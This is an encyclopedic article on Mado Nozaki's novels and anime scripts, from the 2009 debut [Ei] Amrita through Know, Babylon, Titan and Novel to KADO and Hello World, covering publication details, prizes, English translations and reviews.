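# Mado Nozaki: career as novelist and screenwriter

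## The debut with [Ei] Amrita and the early paperbacks, 2009–2013

Mado Nozaki (野﨑まど, also printed 野崎まど) is a Japanese novelist and screenwriter whose first book came out in December 2009. Readers know Nozaki mainly for the science fiction novel *Know* (2013), the suspense series *Babylon*, and *Novel* (2024), whose title is the ordinary Japanese word for "novel". Anime News Network's *Mado NOZAKI* lists Nozaki as a writer of the television series *KADO: The Right Answer* and the film *Hello World*, but only as original creator of the *Babylon* anime, which is based on Nozaki's books.

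Nozaki's early books are all bunko, which are small, cheap paperbacks, usually about 10.5 by 15 centimetres. Publishers use the format largely to reissue hardbacks at a lower price, but they also publish new fiction in it, and Nozaki's first books had no earlier hardback edition. Publishers issue particular lines of books under brand names called imprints, and many Japanese paperback imprints have names ending in "Bunko". Some of these imprints specialise in light novels, which are popular fiction sold mainly to readers in their teens and twenties, usually with manga-style illustrations. The term "light novel" has no strict definition, and people often go by the imprint on the cover.

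Nozaki's debut was a winner in the Dengeki Novel Prize, a manuscript contest that gives winners money and a published book. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan give the Japan SF Award each year to work that is already out. They announce a shortlist first, and Japanese author notes often list a place on such a shortlist as a "nomination" without saying who won. Bookshop staff across the country decide the Japan Booksellers' Award by a vote that ranks the shortlisted books, so a novel can come third or eighth without winning anything.

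### The 2009 prize

The publisher ASCII Media Works and its predecessor MediaWorks had run the Dengeki contest every year since 1994, at first under the name Dengeki Game Novel Prize. The contest's main purpose was to find writers for Dengeki Bunko, the company's light novel imprint. The company published the main prizewinners' books there, with illustrations.

In November 2008 the company announced a second paperback imprint for the following winter, promising entertainment fiction that would cross generations. The imprint, Media Works Bunko, was for a general readership, and it let authors who had moved on from light novels stay with the company. The 16th Dengeki Novel Prize, in 2009, also added a category to find new writers for it. The winner of this Media Works Bunko Prize received 500,000 yen (later raised to a million) and publication on the new imprint.

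Two manuscripts won the prize in its first year: Nozaki's *[Ei] Amrita* and Kaoru Arima's *Taiyō no Akubi* (roughly "The Sun's Yawn"). Accounts of the prize tend to leave out Arima. The author note in *小説*, the National Diet Library's catalogue record of *Novel*, describes Nozaki as the prize's "first recipient", which most readers will take to mean that there was only one. In its blurb for a 2019 reissue of the debut, reproduced in the library's *〈映〉アムリタ 新装版*, Kadokawa, the group to which ASCII Media Works belongs, calls the book a *shodai* winner. *Shodai* refers to the first holder of a title or the first generation of something, and is easier to defend because both books belong to the first round.

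An English note on the website of the Australian bookseller Abbey's contains a different error. It calls *[Ei] Amrita* a "2009 movie", but the book is a novel about people making a film. The note is right that Nozaki won "the first Media Works Bunko Award", though the prize had two first winners. The two winning novels have consecutive ISBNs, and the other six books that launched the imprint have a separate consecutive run.

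### [Ei] Amrita

The character in brackets is 映, read *ei*. It is the first character of *eiga*, "film", and of *eiken*, the usual short form for a student film club. Japanese television listings mark films with the same character in a box, so the title looks a little like an entry in one. *Amrita* is the Sanskrit name for the drink that gives the gods immortality. Sources variously print the brackets as square, angled or round, so anyone searching for the book may need to try each form.

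The main character belongs to an art college's film club and joins an independent production directed by a new student with a reputation as a genius. The blurb on Natively, a site for people who learn Japanese by reading, hints that the film is not an ordinary one. Kadokawa marketed the 2019 edition as an unusual "youth mystery".

Media Works Bunko opened on 16 December 2009 with eight books, and *[Ei] Amrita* and *Taiyō no Akubi* were the newcomers among them. The other six came from writers who had already published with Dengeki Bunko:

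- Hiro Arikawa, *Theater!*
- Hideyuki Furuhashi, *Cerberus*
- Hitoma Iruma, *Tantei Hanasaki Tarō wa Hiramekanai*
- Yukako Kabei, *Custom Child: Tsumi to Batsu*
- Hikaru Sugii, *Subete no Ai ga Yurusareru Shima*
- Soichiro Watase, *Onmyō no Miyako Getsufūtan: Kurobō no Oni*

So the general imprint started with light novelists trying something else and two people who had no previous light novels. This is somewhat relevant to what to call Nozaki.

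### Six novels that turn out to be one sequence

Two more novels followed within eleven months of the debut, and by the end of 2012 there were six.

| Title | Rough meaning | First published | Imprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *[Ei] Amrita* | "[Film] Amrita" | 16 December 2009 | Media Works Bunko |
| *Maitsura Matomo to Omen no Onna* | "Matomo Maitsura and the Woman in the Mask" | 26 April 2010 | Media Works Bunko |
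| *Shinanai Seito Satsujin Jiken* | "The Murder of the Student Who Does Not Die" | 25 October 2010 | Media Works Bunko |
| *Shōsetsuka no Tsukurikata* | "How to Make a Novelist" | 2011 | Media Works Bunko |
| *Perfect Friend* | (English in the original) | 2011 | Media Works Bunko |
| *2* | | 2012 | Media Works Bunko |
| *Nozaki Mado Gekijō* | "Mado Nozaki Theatre" | 2012 | Dengeki Bunko |
| *Nani ka no Goen* | "Some Kind of Bond" | 2013 | Media Works Bunko |

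At least one English-language list incorrectly gives the second title as *Bumen Matome to Omote no Onna*. The Japanese title is 舞面真面とお面の女, which uses the character for "face" or "mask" (面) three times. The hero is a young man whose uncle asks him to solve a riddle in an ancestor's will, and while working on it he meets a girl who wears a mask.

The third book is a murder mystery set in a girls' school. According to the publisher's summary in the National Diet Library's entry for *死なない生徒殺人事件*, the school has a rumour about a pupil with eternal life, and the girl who dies had claimed to be that pupil. According to the blurb on Natively, the story follows a biology teacher new to the school, whom she had approached with this claim. The subtitle contains the name Shikibetsu Kumiko. *Shikibetsu* is the ordinary word for "identification", which suits a mystery about whether a dead girl and an immortal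 one are the same person.

According to an unsigned profile, *Mado Nozaki*, names in Nozaki's fiction often bear on the plot. The profile is a weak source, but the titles support this point. It also describes characters of genius who want to get past human limits, which fits the early novels too, including the director in *[Ei] Amrita*. In *Perfect Friend*, a clever schoolgirl visits a classmate who never comes to school and finds a prodigy far beyond her who sees no use in friends. *Shōsetsuka no Tsukurikata* has a gentler version of the idea, in which a beginning author gives writing lessons to a woman who believes she has thought of the most interesting novel in the world.

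Each of these five books can be read on its own, and a reader in 2011 could have taken them for separate mysteries by an author with a few fixed interests. *2* connects them by bringing back their characters. It opens with a young actor who has just joined a famous theatre company when a woman arrives, the company breaks up, and she announces that she is going to make a film. She is the director from *[Ei] Amrita*, and characters from the other four novels reappear around her. The book is therefore both a sequel to the debut and the last part of a sequence that had not been apparent until then. It is a poor place to start, although its title suggests only one earlier volume.

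The *Mado Nozaki* profile also counts six volumes in this group and describes them as linked by characters and themes. Kadokawa published new editions of the debut in September 2019 and the third novel in October, around the time *Hello World* reached cinemas and the *Babylon* anime began on television. The blurb for the new edition of the debut introduces Nozaki through the anime titles, so Kadokawa was evidently seeking a new audience.

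### The comic books, and whether Nozaki is a light novel author

*Nozaki Mado Gekijō*, by contrast, collects very short comic pieces, many of which first ran in Dengeki Bunko's magazine. Much of the humour depends on diagrams and odd page layouts. The series title, *Dokusō Tanpen Shirīzu*, roughly means "inventive short pieces". Dengeki Bunko published both this collection and a later second one.

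*Nani ka no Goen* is lighter than the six novels but is still a conventional story. A kind-hearted student meets a talking white rabbit and finds he can see the threads that connect people. The rabbit wants his help joining them. The book had a second volume.

The numbers on the 2019 reissues help to confirm which books belong to the general imprint. Japanese paperback imprints commonly give each author a code and number that author's volumes. Under Nozaki's code at Media Works Bunko, the reissued *[Ei] Amrita* is number 9 and *Shinanai Seito Satsujin Jiken* is number 11. The eight volumes before number 9 match the six linked novels and the two *Nani ka no Goen* books. The comic collections are not counted because they came out on the other imprint.

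Of the books Nozaki published in these years, only the two collections of comic sketches count as light novels by imprint. They came out from Dengeki Bunko, though they are about as unlike a typical light novel series as anything it publishes. The other books came out on a list for general readers.

The light novel label still has some basis. Nozaki debuted through a light novel contest, the general imprint was an offshoot of the light novel one, and several of the books feature schools or student clubs. A reader who goes by setting and the characters' ages could class *Perfect Friend* as either a light novel or general fiction. The library catalogue doesn't settle the question, because it files both the early paperbacks and *Novel* under 913.6, the number for modern Japanese fiction. English-language sites use the label even more loosely. Anime News Network lists the *Hello World* book as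 a light novel, though Shueisha published it on a general paperback imprint.

*[Ei] Amrita* won in a 2009 contest category created to find books for people outside the light novel readership. Nozaki started out in a light novel publisher's contest, but it is wrong to call him a light novel author on the basis of the debut or the five novels that followed it. In 2013 Nozaki also began to publish outside the Kadokawa group, when Hayakawa, a house with a long science fiction list, brought out *Know*.

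## Science fiction and suspense novels since 2013, with their prizes and translations

Hayakawa was the first of three publishers outside the Kadokawa group to bring out Nozaki's novels. Kodansha started the *Babylon* series in 2015 and later published *Titan* and *Novel*. Shueisha published only the novel version of the film *Hello World*.

| Title | Publisher or imprint | First published | English edition |
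|---|---|---|---|
| *Know* | Hayakawa Bunko JA | July 2013 | No |
| *Fantasista Doll: Eve* | Hayakawa Bunko JA | September 2013 | No |
| *Babylon 1: Onna* ("Woman") | Kodansha Taiga | 20 October 2015 | No |
| *Babylon 2: Shi* ("Death") | Kodansha Taiga | 20 July 2016 | No |
| *Babylon 3: Owari* ("End") | Kodansha Taiga | 22 November 2017 | No |
| *Hello World* | Shueisha Bunko | 21 June 2019 | July 2021 |
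| *Titan* | Kodansha | April 2020 | October 2022 |
| *Novel* | Kodansha | November 2024 | No |

### Know

Hayakawa has published *S-F Magazine*, the main Japanese science fiction periodical, since 1959. *Know* was number 1121 in Hayakawa Bunko JA, the publisher's paperback line for Japanese authors. The line is well known to people who follow Japanese science fiction, few of whom had much reason to watch Media Works Bunko.

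Neither a light novel background nor paperback publication ruled a writer out for the Japan SF Award. Tow Ubukata, who like Nozaki started out with a prize from a Kadokawa light novel contest, won the award for 2003 with *Mardock Scramble*, which Hayakawa had published as three JA paperbacks.

*know* takes place in Kyoto in the 2080s, when the law requires people to have an implant that connects the brain to the network. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue, an official at the government's information agency discovers a message in the network from his old professor, who disappeared 14 years earlier. The trail leads him to a girl called Shiru, whose name is the Japanese verb "to know". She is another of Nozaki's prodigies, but this time there is a technological reason for her abilities.

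*Know* was nominated for the 34th Japan SF Award and the Daigaku Dokushojin Taisho, according to the author note in the National Diet Library's record of *Novel*. The Japan SF Award went to Dempow Torishima's *Kaikin no To*, since published in English as *Sisyphean*. University literature clubs give the Daigaku Dokushojin Taisho to a book they want other students to read. The note doesn't give the result of that prize, but *Know* probably didn't win, since publishers write these notes to sell books and would likely have mentioned a win.

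The first nomination came from a prize run by professional science fiction writers, and the second from one run by students, who were much closer to Nozaki's existing audience.

Two months later, Hayakawa published a second Nozaki book, *Fantasista Doll: Eve*, a short prequel to the television anime *Fantasista Doll*. The anime ran from July to September 2013 and follows a schoolgirl who commands fighting girls stored in cards. The prequel is about the scientist whose research leads to the dolls, and it is much darker than the series. Nozaki wrote this tie-in but not the anime itself, so it belongs with the novels rather than the screenwriting.

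### Babylon

Kodansha launched the paperback imprint Kodansha Taiga on 20 October 2015, with the first *Babylon* novel among its opening titles. It was the second imprint Nozaki had helped to launch, after Media Works Bunko in 2009. Like that imprint, Taiga mostly publishes new fiction and gives it illustrated covers. Zain was the artist for *Babylon*.

The series starts as a legal thriller. Zen Seizaki, a Tokyo prosecutor, is investigating a drug company over falsified test results when he finds a bloodstained sheet of paper covered with the letter F. His inquiries lead him to an election in Shin'iki, a newly created district west of Tokyo where politicians plan to try out new laws, including one that would give people a legal right to kill themselves.

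According to the National Diet Library's summary of the second volume, 64 people die together immediately after this law is announced, and Seizaki takes charge of a secret team to find Kaika Itsuki, the politician responsible. A woman named Ai Magase, whom the summaries of both later volumes call "the worst woman", is behind the deaths. By the third volume, according to the National Diet Library's *バビロン 3*, the law has spread around the world and suicides have risen sharply. The leaders of the G7 countries meet in the United States to debate life and death, and Magase is getting closer to them.

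Readers who expect the prosecutor to solve a case may be disconcerted when a story about drug trials becomes one about heads of government trying to define good and evil. The characters' names hint at this from the beginning. Seizaki's surname contains the character for "right" or "correct" (正), and his first name, Zen, is written with the character for "good" (善). Magase's full name, 曲世愛, combines "bend", "world" and "love".

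It is less clear whether the series is finished. News reports have called the third volume the last, and its subtitle, *Owari*, means "end". The same character appears as *Tsui* in some English lists. But Kodansha's description of the e-book, which the library reproduces, doesn't call it a final volume. The closing line, that the end of the world is now beginning, could describe either a finale or a cliffhanger.

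Kodansha's paperback numbering also suggests that *Babylon* has in practice ended with its third book, which is number 3 under Nozaki's code at the Taiga imprint. Number 4, according to the National Diet Library, is the paperback of *Titan*, published in January 2023. Kodansha had therefore gone more than five years without adding a *Babylon* volume to the imprint, but that isn't the same as an announcement that the story is complete.

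### Titan

*Titan* came out in April 2020 at the size Japanese publishers use for new general fiction, about 20 centimetres tall. Nozaki's novels from the previous seven years had all been bunko, or small-format paperbacks. Kodansha reissued *Titan* as a bunko in 2023.

In the novel's future, a network of AI systems called Titan does nearly all the work, and people are free to do as they like. Seika Naishō studies psychology as a hobby. According to the National Diet Library's summary, she is offered a job by a man named Narain, one of the few people in the world who still have one. He wants her to be the therapist for Coeus, a part of the network that has started to malfunction for no obvious reason. Her first name is written with the ordinary Japanese word for "results" or "achievement" (成果), and Coeus is named after one of the Titans of Greek myth.

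According to second-hand reports, *Titan* was nominated for the 41st Japan SF Award and the 42nd Yoshikawa Eiji Prize for New Writers. The Yoshikawa prize is a general literary award that Kodansha supports, and despite its name it often goes to people who have been publishing for years. These nominations are less certain than the two for *Know*. *Titan* won neither prize. The SF award went to Jōji Hayashi and Hiroe Suga, and the Yoshikawa prize went to Shigeaki Katō and Ayano Takeda.

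The American publisher Seven Seas Entertainment, which specialises in Japanese comics and light novels, bought the English rights to *Titan*. *Seven Seas Licenses Mado Nozaki's Titan Novel (Airship Imprint)*, a press release of 19 January 2022, announced an early digital edition and a printed book in September. The American science fiction and fantasy trade magazine *Locus* lists the printed book under October 2022, with 496 pages and Evan Ward as translator.

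The magazine's review, *Jake Casella Brookins Reviews Titan by Mado Nozaki*, appeared the next month. Brookins liked the quiet parts best, when Seika and Coeus spend long stretches looking at the landscape, talking about what makes someone a person, and learning to cook for each other. The book also has chases and fights between machines the size of skyscrapers, but Brookins thought it was contemplative and even soft at heart, and compared it to Becky Chambers's gentle robot story *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*.

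Brookins complained that the future seemed strangely old-fashioned, with 12.5 billion people consuming as much as they please and no sign of climate change. The prominence of Freud and Jung added to the impression of a novel from the 1940s or 1950s. Brookins could mostly accept this as part of the book's style, but found it much harder to overlook the casual treatment of sexual harassment and a plot device in which someone uses false rape charges to blackmail Seika into the job.

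The main objection is that Seika and Coeus try to establish what work is by discussing art and the physics of heat, but leave out economics almost entirely. Brookins pointed out that Coeus contains all human knowledge yet has apparently never come across the labour theory of value, the idea that a product's value comes from the labour needed to make it.

This is a serious criticism of *Titan*, because Kodansha's description of the 2023 paperback opens with the question of why we work. One could defend Seika's side of the conversation because she has never had a job and knows no one who has, but that defence doesn't apply to Coeus's side.

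JD, a fan writing on a small review site, was warmer in *titan a novel review*. JD had been badly disappointed by the ending of *KADO: The Right Answer*, the anime that Nozaki wrote in 2017, and came to the novel with low expectations of its ending, but thought *Titan* a great and moving story by comparison. JD explained this by saying that a novelist doesn't have to wrap everything up within one television season and a budget.

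### What English readers can get

*Titan* was the second of Nozaki's novels to come out in English. The first was *Hello World*, Nozaki's novelization of the film, in which Naomi, a shy, bookish boy, meets his future self, who wants him to save Ruri, a classmate who will die in an accident soon after she and Naomi start dating. The Japanese edition was nominated for the 2020 Seiun Award for best Japanese novel, which members of Japan's national science fiction convention decide by vote.

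Seven Seas Entertainment's *Seven Seas Licenses Hello World Light Novel and Manga* (2020) announced the English rights to two books titled *Hello World* on 30 November. Nozaki wrote the novel, and Yoshihiro Sono and Manatsu Suzuki made the manga, which Seven Seas planned to publish in a single volume a month after the novel. Penguin, whose parent company distributes Seven Seas books, lists the novel at 336 pages, with a publication date of 13 July 2021.

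The distributor's New Zealand author page, Penguin's *Books by Mado Nozaki*, lists only these two titles. English readers therefore have one novel that began as a film and one that began as a book. They don't have *Know*, Nozaki's first novel to be considered for the SF award, or *Babylon*, though Penguin Random House advertises *Titan* as "By the writer of Babylon and HELLO WORLD". Most English-speaking customers who recognise *Babylon* will know it from the 2019 anime.

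Airship, Seven Seas' light novel imprint, published both translations. Kodansha had first published *Titan* as general fiction, and the "light novel" label comes from the American edition. This led at least one reviewer, Brookins, to give "light novel" as the book's Japanese publishing category and compare that category to modern young adult fiction.

### Novel and the booksellers' vote

Kodansha published *Novel* in November 2024 in the same large format as *Titan*, but it is much shorter, at 218 pages. Of Nozaki's books for Kodansha, it has the premise least like science fiction. Shūji Utsumi reads Osamu Dazai's "Run, Melos!" at the age of five and devotes his life to fiction from then on. The story, a standard text in Japanese schools, is about a man who races to keep a promise to the friend held hostage in his place. At twelve, Utsumi meets a boy who becomes his lifelong friend, and the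 two sneak into an overgrown house that holds a secret and where a novelist is supposed to live.

According to Kodansha's e-book description, which the National Diet Library reproduces, the book's main question is why people read novels at all. The library notes that the book has a bibliography, which is unusual for fiction but suits a story about a lifetime of reading.

*Novel* came third in the 2025 Japan Booksellers' Award, in which booksellers vote in two rounds for the book they most want to recommend to customers. In the first round, 652 booksellers from 488 shops voted, and the ten leading books became the finalists (Honya Taisho, 2025). In the second, which closed on 2 March, voters had to read all ten books, choose their top three and give reasons. Honya Taisho's *2025 HonyaTaisho* (2025), the organisers' announcement of the result on 9 April, reports that 441 booksellers from 336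 shops did so.

Akiko Abe's *Cafuné*, another Kodansha book, won. It is about a woman who joins a housekeeping service after her younger brother's sudden death. Kazumasa Hayami's *The Baseball Mom*, from Shogakukan, came second.

Third place was a strong result for *Novel*. The award covers novels published in the year up to the end of November, and *Novel* appeared in the last two weeks of that period, so booksellers had far less time to read it before the first round than for one published in spring. It also finished ahead of books by authors with much larger general readerships. Riku Onda, who had won the award twice, came sixth with *Spring*, Ryō Asai came eighth, and Mina Miyajima's sequel to the previous year's winner came tenth.

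The bookseller's comment that the organisers printed beside *Novel* is more about reading than the plot. The bookseller thought that anyone who had ever wondered about the point of novels would finish the book glad to have been reading novels.

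## Anime scripts and adaptations

Between the third *Babylon* novel in November 2017 and *Titan* in April 2020, Nozaki's only new novel was *Hello World*, which began as a film. Nozaki had been working in anime since at least 2015 and had credits on five anime by the end of 2019. Another writer scripted one of them, *Babylon*.

Anime credits separate several jobs that short profiles tend to treat as one. The writer credited with series composition (*shirīzu kōsei*) plans a television series' overall story, decides what happens in each episode, and often writes many of the episodes. "Script" and "screenplay" both translate *kyakuhon*, the credit for writing a particular episode or film. The original creator (*gensaku*) wrote the work that an adaptation draws on. Some original creators advise the production closely and others do little more than agree to it, but both get the same credit.

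Nozaki wrote the scripts for *KADO: The Right Answer*, but the studio, Toei Animation, is credited as its original creator. Nozaki is credited as the original creator of the *Babylon* anime, which involved far less screenwriting.

| Work | First shown in Japan | Nozaki's credit | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KADO: The Right Answer* (television) | 7 April 2017 | Series composition, script | Kazuya Murata (chief), Masaki Watanabe |
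| *KADO: Beyond Information* (compilation) | 22 May 2018 | Screenplay | Masaki Watanabe |
| *Another World* (three-part spin-off) | 13 September 2019 | Series composition | A different director for each part |
| *Hello World* (film) | 20 September 2019 | Screenplay | Tomohiko Ito |
| *Babylon* (television) | 6 October 2019 | Original creator | Kiyotaka Suzuki |

The credits in the third column come from Anime News Network's *Mado Nozaki* entry, which the site's users can edit. Toei's own staff list for *KADO* puts Nozaki only under "Screenplay", but it includes no other writer, so the difference from Anime News Network hardly matters.

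### KADO: The Right Answer

Toei confirmed the project in a presentation of its financial results in autumn 2015, a couple of months after a website for it appeared. Loo, in *Toei Makes Original Anime "Kado"*, reported the news under an early English title, *"Kado" - Correct Answer for…*, and listed Nozaki first among the staff, as the novelist behind the Hayakawa books *Know* and *Fantasista Doll: Eve*. English-speaking anime fans therefore knew Nozaki from the start as a science fiction writer, not as the author of the Media Works paperbacks.

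The following March, Anime News Network (2016), citing a Toei flyer, reported that *KADO* would be the studio's first computer-animated television series. Kazuya Murata, who had directed the science fiction series *Gargantia on the Verdurous Planet*, was in overall charge, and Masaki Watanabe worked under him as series director. English reports use "director", "general director" and "chief director" for Murata's job.

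When Toei Animation announced the cast and broadcast dates, it said that Nozaki had created the script and "built the world of KADO", and described Nozaki as a novelist "expected to lead the next generation". It mentioned two of Nozaki's books, *Know* and *2*. The second is the last of six linked novels, so it was an odd recommendation for newcomers.

In the series, a cube two kilometres across appears at Haneda airport in Tokyo and swallows a plane with 252 passengers. One of them, the government negotiator Kojiro Shindo, agrees to speak for the being inside, Yaha-kui zaShunina, who wants to advance humanity by giving it new technology.

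The story seems to have changed during production. Sherman's *Takaya Kamikawa Joins Cast of Kado* translates the plot summary from the 2016 flyer, in which Shindo is a senior official in the Cabinet Office who later enters parliament. In the same summary, the passengers' phones all show a message from zaShunina telling the Japanese people that he will intervene in the country's internal affairs. By 2017 Shindo worked for the foreign ministry, and gifts had largely replaced the political demands. Toei Animation's catalogue page, *KADO*, still gave the Cabinet Office version after the series began airing, so anyone who relies on it will describe an earlier plan for the story.

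*KADO* ran for twelve episodes, from 7 April to 30 June 2017, on Tokyo MX, MBS and BS Fuji. It also had a recap halfway through and a prologue, episode 0, which in Japan was available only on Amazon Prime Video. In the prologue, Shindo saves a small metal-plating factory from closure, and in episode 11 the same factory builds the device that the heroes need against zaShunina. Series composition involves planning this kind of early setup, but people who watched only on television never saw the prologue.

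The series' first eight episodes are mostly about how governments, scientists and the media would deal with such gifts. The first is a source of unlimited energy, and the next removes the need for sleep. Kanata Shinawa, the scientist who works out how to make the energy source from folded paper, is another of Nozaki's prodigies, and her first name means "far beyond".

In episode 9, zaShunina tries to kill Shindo, and the woman who has been negotiating for Japan turns out to come from zaShunina's higher dimension. She and Shindo fall in love, and their plan to stop zaShunina depends on their daughter, who is already sixteen because they used one of his devices to alter time.

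This was very different from the show's publicity. In Toei's announcement, M.A.O, who voiced the Japanese negotiator, called the progress of the negotiations the highlight of the show. Hiroaki Miura, who voiced Shindo, praised the show as well-structured science fiction of a kind rarely seen in anime. The turn probably explains much of the disappointment with the ending, including that of JD, the fan who later reviewed *Titan*. Guardian Enzo, the reviewer at the blog Lost in Anime, wrote in 2020 that *KADO* and *Babylon* showed Nozaki was much better at thinking up interesting concepts than at carrying them out.

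*KADO: Beyond Information* condensed the series into two hours the following year. Nozaki has a screenplay credit, but the film shouldn't count as a second original film script alongside *Hello World*.

Nozaki's involvement in the *KADO* manga is less certain. According to the author note on the Abbey's website, Nozaki worked on the scripts for "the manga and anime", but Anime News Network's list of Nozaki's credits includes no *KADO* manga. The Abbey's note also calls *[Ei] Amrita* a movie, so it isn't enough to establish a manga credit.

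### Hello World

*Hello World* began with Katsuhiro Takei of Toho, one of the producers of *Your Name*. Since about 2015 he had hoped to make a computer-animated science fiction film with the director Tomohiko Ito, whose only previous films belonged to the *Sword Art Online* franchise. The studio was Graphinica, which had worked on the 2014 film *Expelled from Paradise*. Kōichi Noguchi, the producer of *KADO*, had also produced *Expelled from Paradise*, so both of Nozaki's original screen stories came from a fairly small circle of people trying to make computer animation succeed in Japan.

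In *Hello World*, Clements (2023) quotes an interview in which Ito explained the film's look. Ito thought Japanese studios couldn't compete with American ones at three-dimensional animation but might find a place of their own by making computer images look like traditional drawings.

Shortly before the film opened, the anime magazine *Animage* ran a joke interview in which Nozaki claimed to have come back from two weeks in the future to question himself about the film's success. Despite the format, it contains the most useful account of how he wrote the script. According to Clements, Nozaki credited Ito and Takei with exhaustive planning meetings, which had settled so much of the plot that he always knew what to write next: "The skeleton was all there." The meetings had started from the idea of three versions of one person in different timelines, and of one person loved by two others.

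This account is specific enough to believe, even though writers tend to be generous to their colleagues in publicity interviews. Ito also drew the storyboard, the shot-by-shot plan of the film, according to Anime News Network's *Hello World (movie)*. Nozaki wrote the screenplay alone, but the story is also Ito's and Takei's, unlike *Know* and *Titan*, which are entirely Nozaki's.

News of the anime film *Hello World* came in December 2018. Loo, in *Sword Art Online Director Makes Sci-Fi Romance Anime Film 'Hello World'*, called it an original film and named Nozaki as screenwriter and Yukiko Horiguchi, known for *K-On!*, as character designer. Toho released it in Japan on 20 September 2019, and its entry in the Japanese film database JFDB, *HELLO WORLD*, gives its length as 98 minutes.

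The film complicates its rescue plot by making Naomi's Kyoto a digital copy of the city. His older self has entered the copy from outside and isn't telling him everything. Clements especially liked how the two Naomis disagree about Ruri, the girl they are trying to save. The older one sees her as a lost love, while the younger finds her frightening and not his type, and the story gradually becomes a contest between the two. Clements was writing for the blog of the film's British distributor, Anime Limited, a few days before it released the disc, so he could be expected to praise the film.

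Other reviewers also liked the film but had reservations about the ending. The British publication Buzz Magazine found it a compelling love story and a substantial piece of science fiction, but thought the ending was perhaps too drawn out. Guardian Enzo called it "rather good" and considered the main twist the strongest part of the script. He had trouble with the third act, especially the last scene on the moon, which seems to mean that neither Naomi's world nor his older self's is real. Enzo offered an explanation but admitted that it might be completely wrong.

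The film opened at number six at the Japanese box office. In China, it opened at number one in June 2021 and earned more in one weekend than in its whole Japanese run. In 2020, the film was nominated for the Seiun Award for best dramatic presentation, and the novel was nominated in the Japanese novel category.

Shueisha had published that novel on 21 June 2019, three months before the film opened, which has caused some confusion about which came first. It makes more sense to call the book Nozaki's novel version of the film, because Loo had reported six months before the book appeared that Nozaki was writing the screenplay for an original film, and the planning had begun even earlier. The film's own Twitter account, however, announced the book as an *eiga gensaku shōsetsu*, which would normally mean the novel that a film is based on. The book is close to the film, and Clements quotes the book's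 last line, about the empty pages of a new world, to describe where the film ends.

Two manga followed, though neither is Nozaki's own work in the way the novel is. Manatsu Suzuki and Yoshihiro Sono adapted the film in the magazine *Ultra Jump* from July 2019 to March 2020, and Seven Seas translated this version. Rippo Inukai's *Hello World If* began on the website Shonen Jump+ in August 2019.

Nozaki wrote two further pieces of the story. *Another World* is a three-part anime that the Japanese video service Hikari TV released between 13 September and 4 October 2019, starting a week before the film. It follows the older Naomi through the years before he meets his younger self. Nozaki is credited with series composition and wrote all three episodes, while Ito supervised. The other piece, *Into the Distance*, is an e-book about what the characters do later. According to Clements, it links the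 still pictures behind the film's closing credits.

The spin-off shorts may help viewers who were puzzled by the film. Rog, a commenter on Enzo's review, said the last act was confusing partly because the film left out material that the shorts supply. Rog added that the first short gives Ruri clearer reasons for what she does. There was only one novel and the film wasn't based on it, although Rog took the film for an adaptation of "the original novels".

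### Babylon

The anime *Babylon* adapts Nozaki's three Kodansha novels, which were all out before the adaptation was announced in March 2018. Minaka Sakamoto, not Nozaki, wrote the script. Kiyotaka Suzuki directed the anime at Revoroot, a young studio that then belonged to the production company Twin Engine.

Sherman reported in *Babylon TV Anime Reveals 1st Promo Video, Cast, October Premiere* that the series would air on Tokyo MX and BS11 in Japan and stream exclusively on Amazon Prime Video in Japan and abroad. English speakers who couldn't read the novels could therefore watch the series.

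The first three episodes of *Babylon* came out together on 6 October 2019, and the next four followed weekly from 28 October. The last five were delayed and ran from 30 December to 27 January 2020. Each group had its own title, which Mateo, in *Sentai Filmworks Licenses Babylon Anime for Home Video Release*, translates as "One Drop of Poison", "The Chosen Death" and "Twisted World". The groups correspond roughly to the three novels. The Japanese for "Twisted World", *Magaru Sekai*, contains the two characters in the surname of Ai Magase, the woman behind the deaths. The last episode has the same one-character title as the third book, 終.

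Nobuhide Takishita's manga version had started on Kodansha's Comic Days website in February 2019. It ended on 7 October, the day after the anime began, and Kodansha published both volumes that week. Nozaki is the original creator of the manga too. The American company Sentai Filmworks released the anime on Blu-ray in May 2021.

The reception of the *Babylon* anime is hard to judge from a few online opinions. Enzo used the anime as evidence that Nozaki's ideas are better than their execution. Rog, who likes Nozaki's work, thought *Babylon* got "a lot of undeserved hate", which suggests that many other viewers disliked it.

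Enzo's criticism is fairer to some of these works than to others. Nozaki planned and wrote *KADO*, so it is reasonable to hold Nozaki responsible for its sudden change of direction. The moon scene in *Hello World* came from a plot that three people developed together. The premise and main events of *Babylon* are Nozaki's, but Sakamoto and Suzuki were responsible for the pacing and for choosing what to keep from three novels in twelve episodes, so the books may not share any faults in how the anime handled its premise.

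*Hello World* and *Babylon* opened sixteen days apart in the autumn of 2019, and publicity for both used Nozaki's name, so the difference in Nozaki's involvement was easy to miss. For the film *Hello World*, Nozaki attended the planning meetings and wrote the screenplay, then the novel. *Babylon* required nothing from Nozaki beyond the existing books, the last of which was nearly two years old.

Anime News Network lists no screen work by Nozaki that began after *Babylon*. Users add the credits, so a small or recent one could be missing, but they would be unlikely to overlook another series or film on the scale of *KADO* or *Hello World*.
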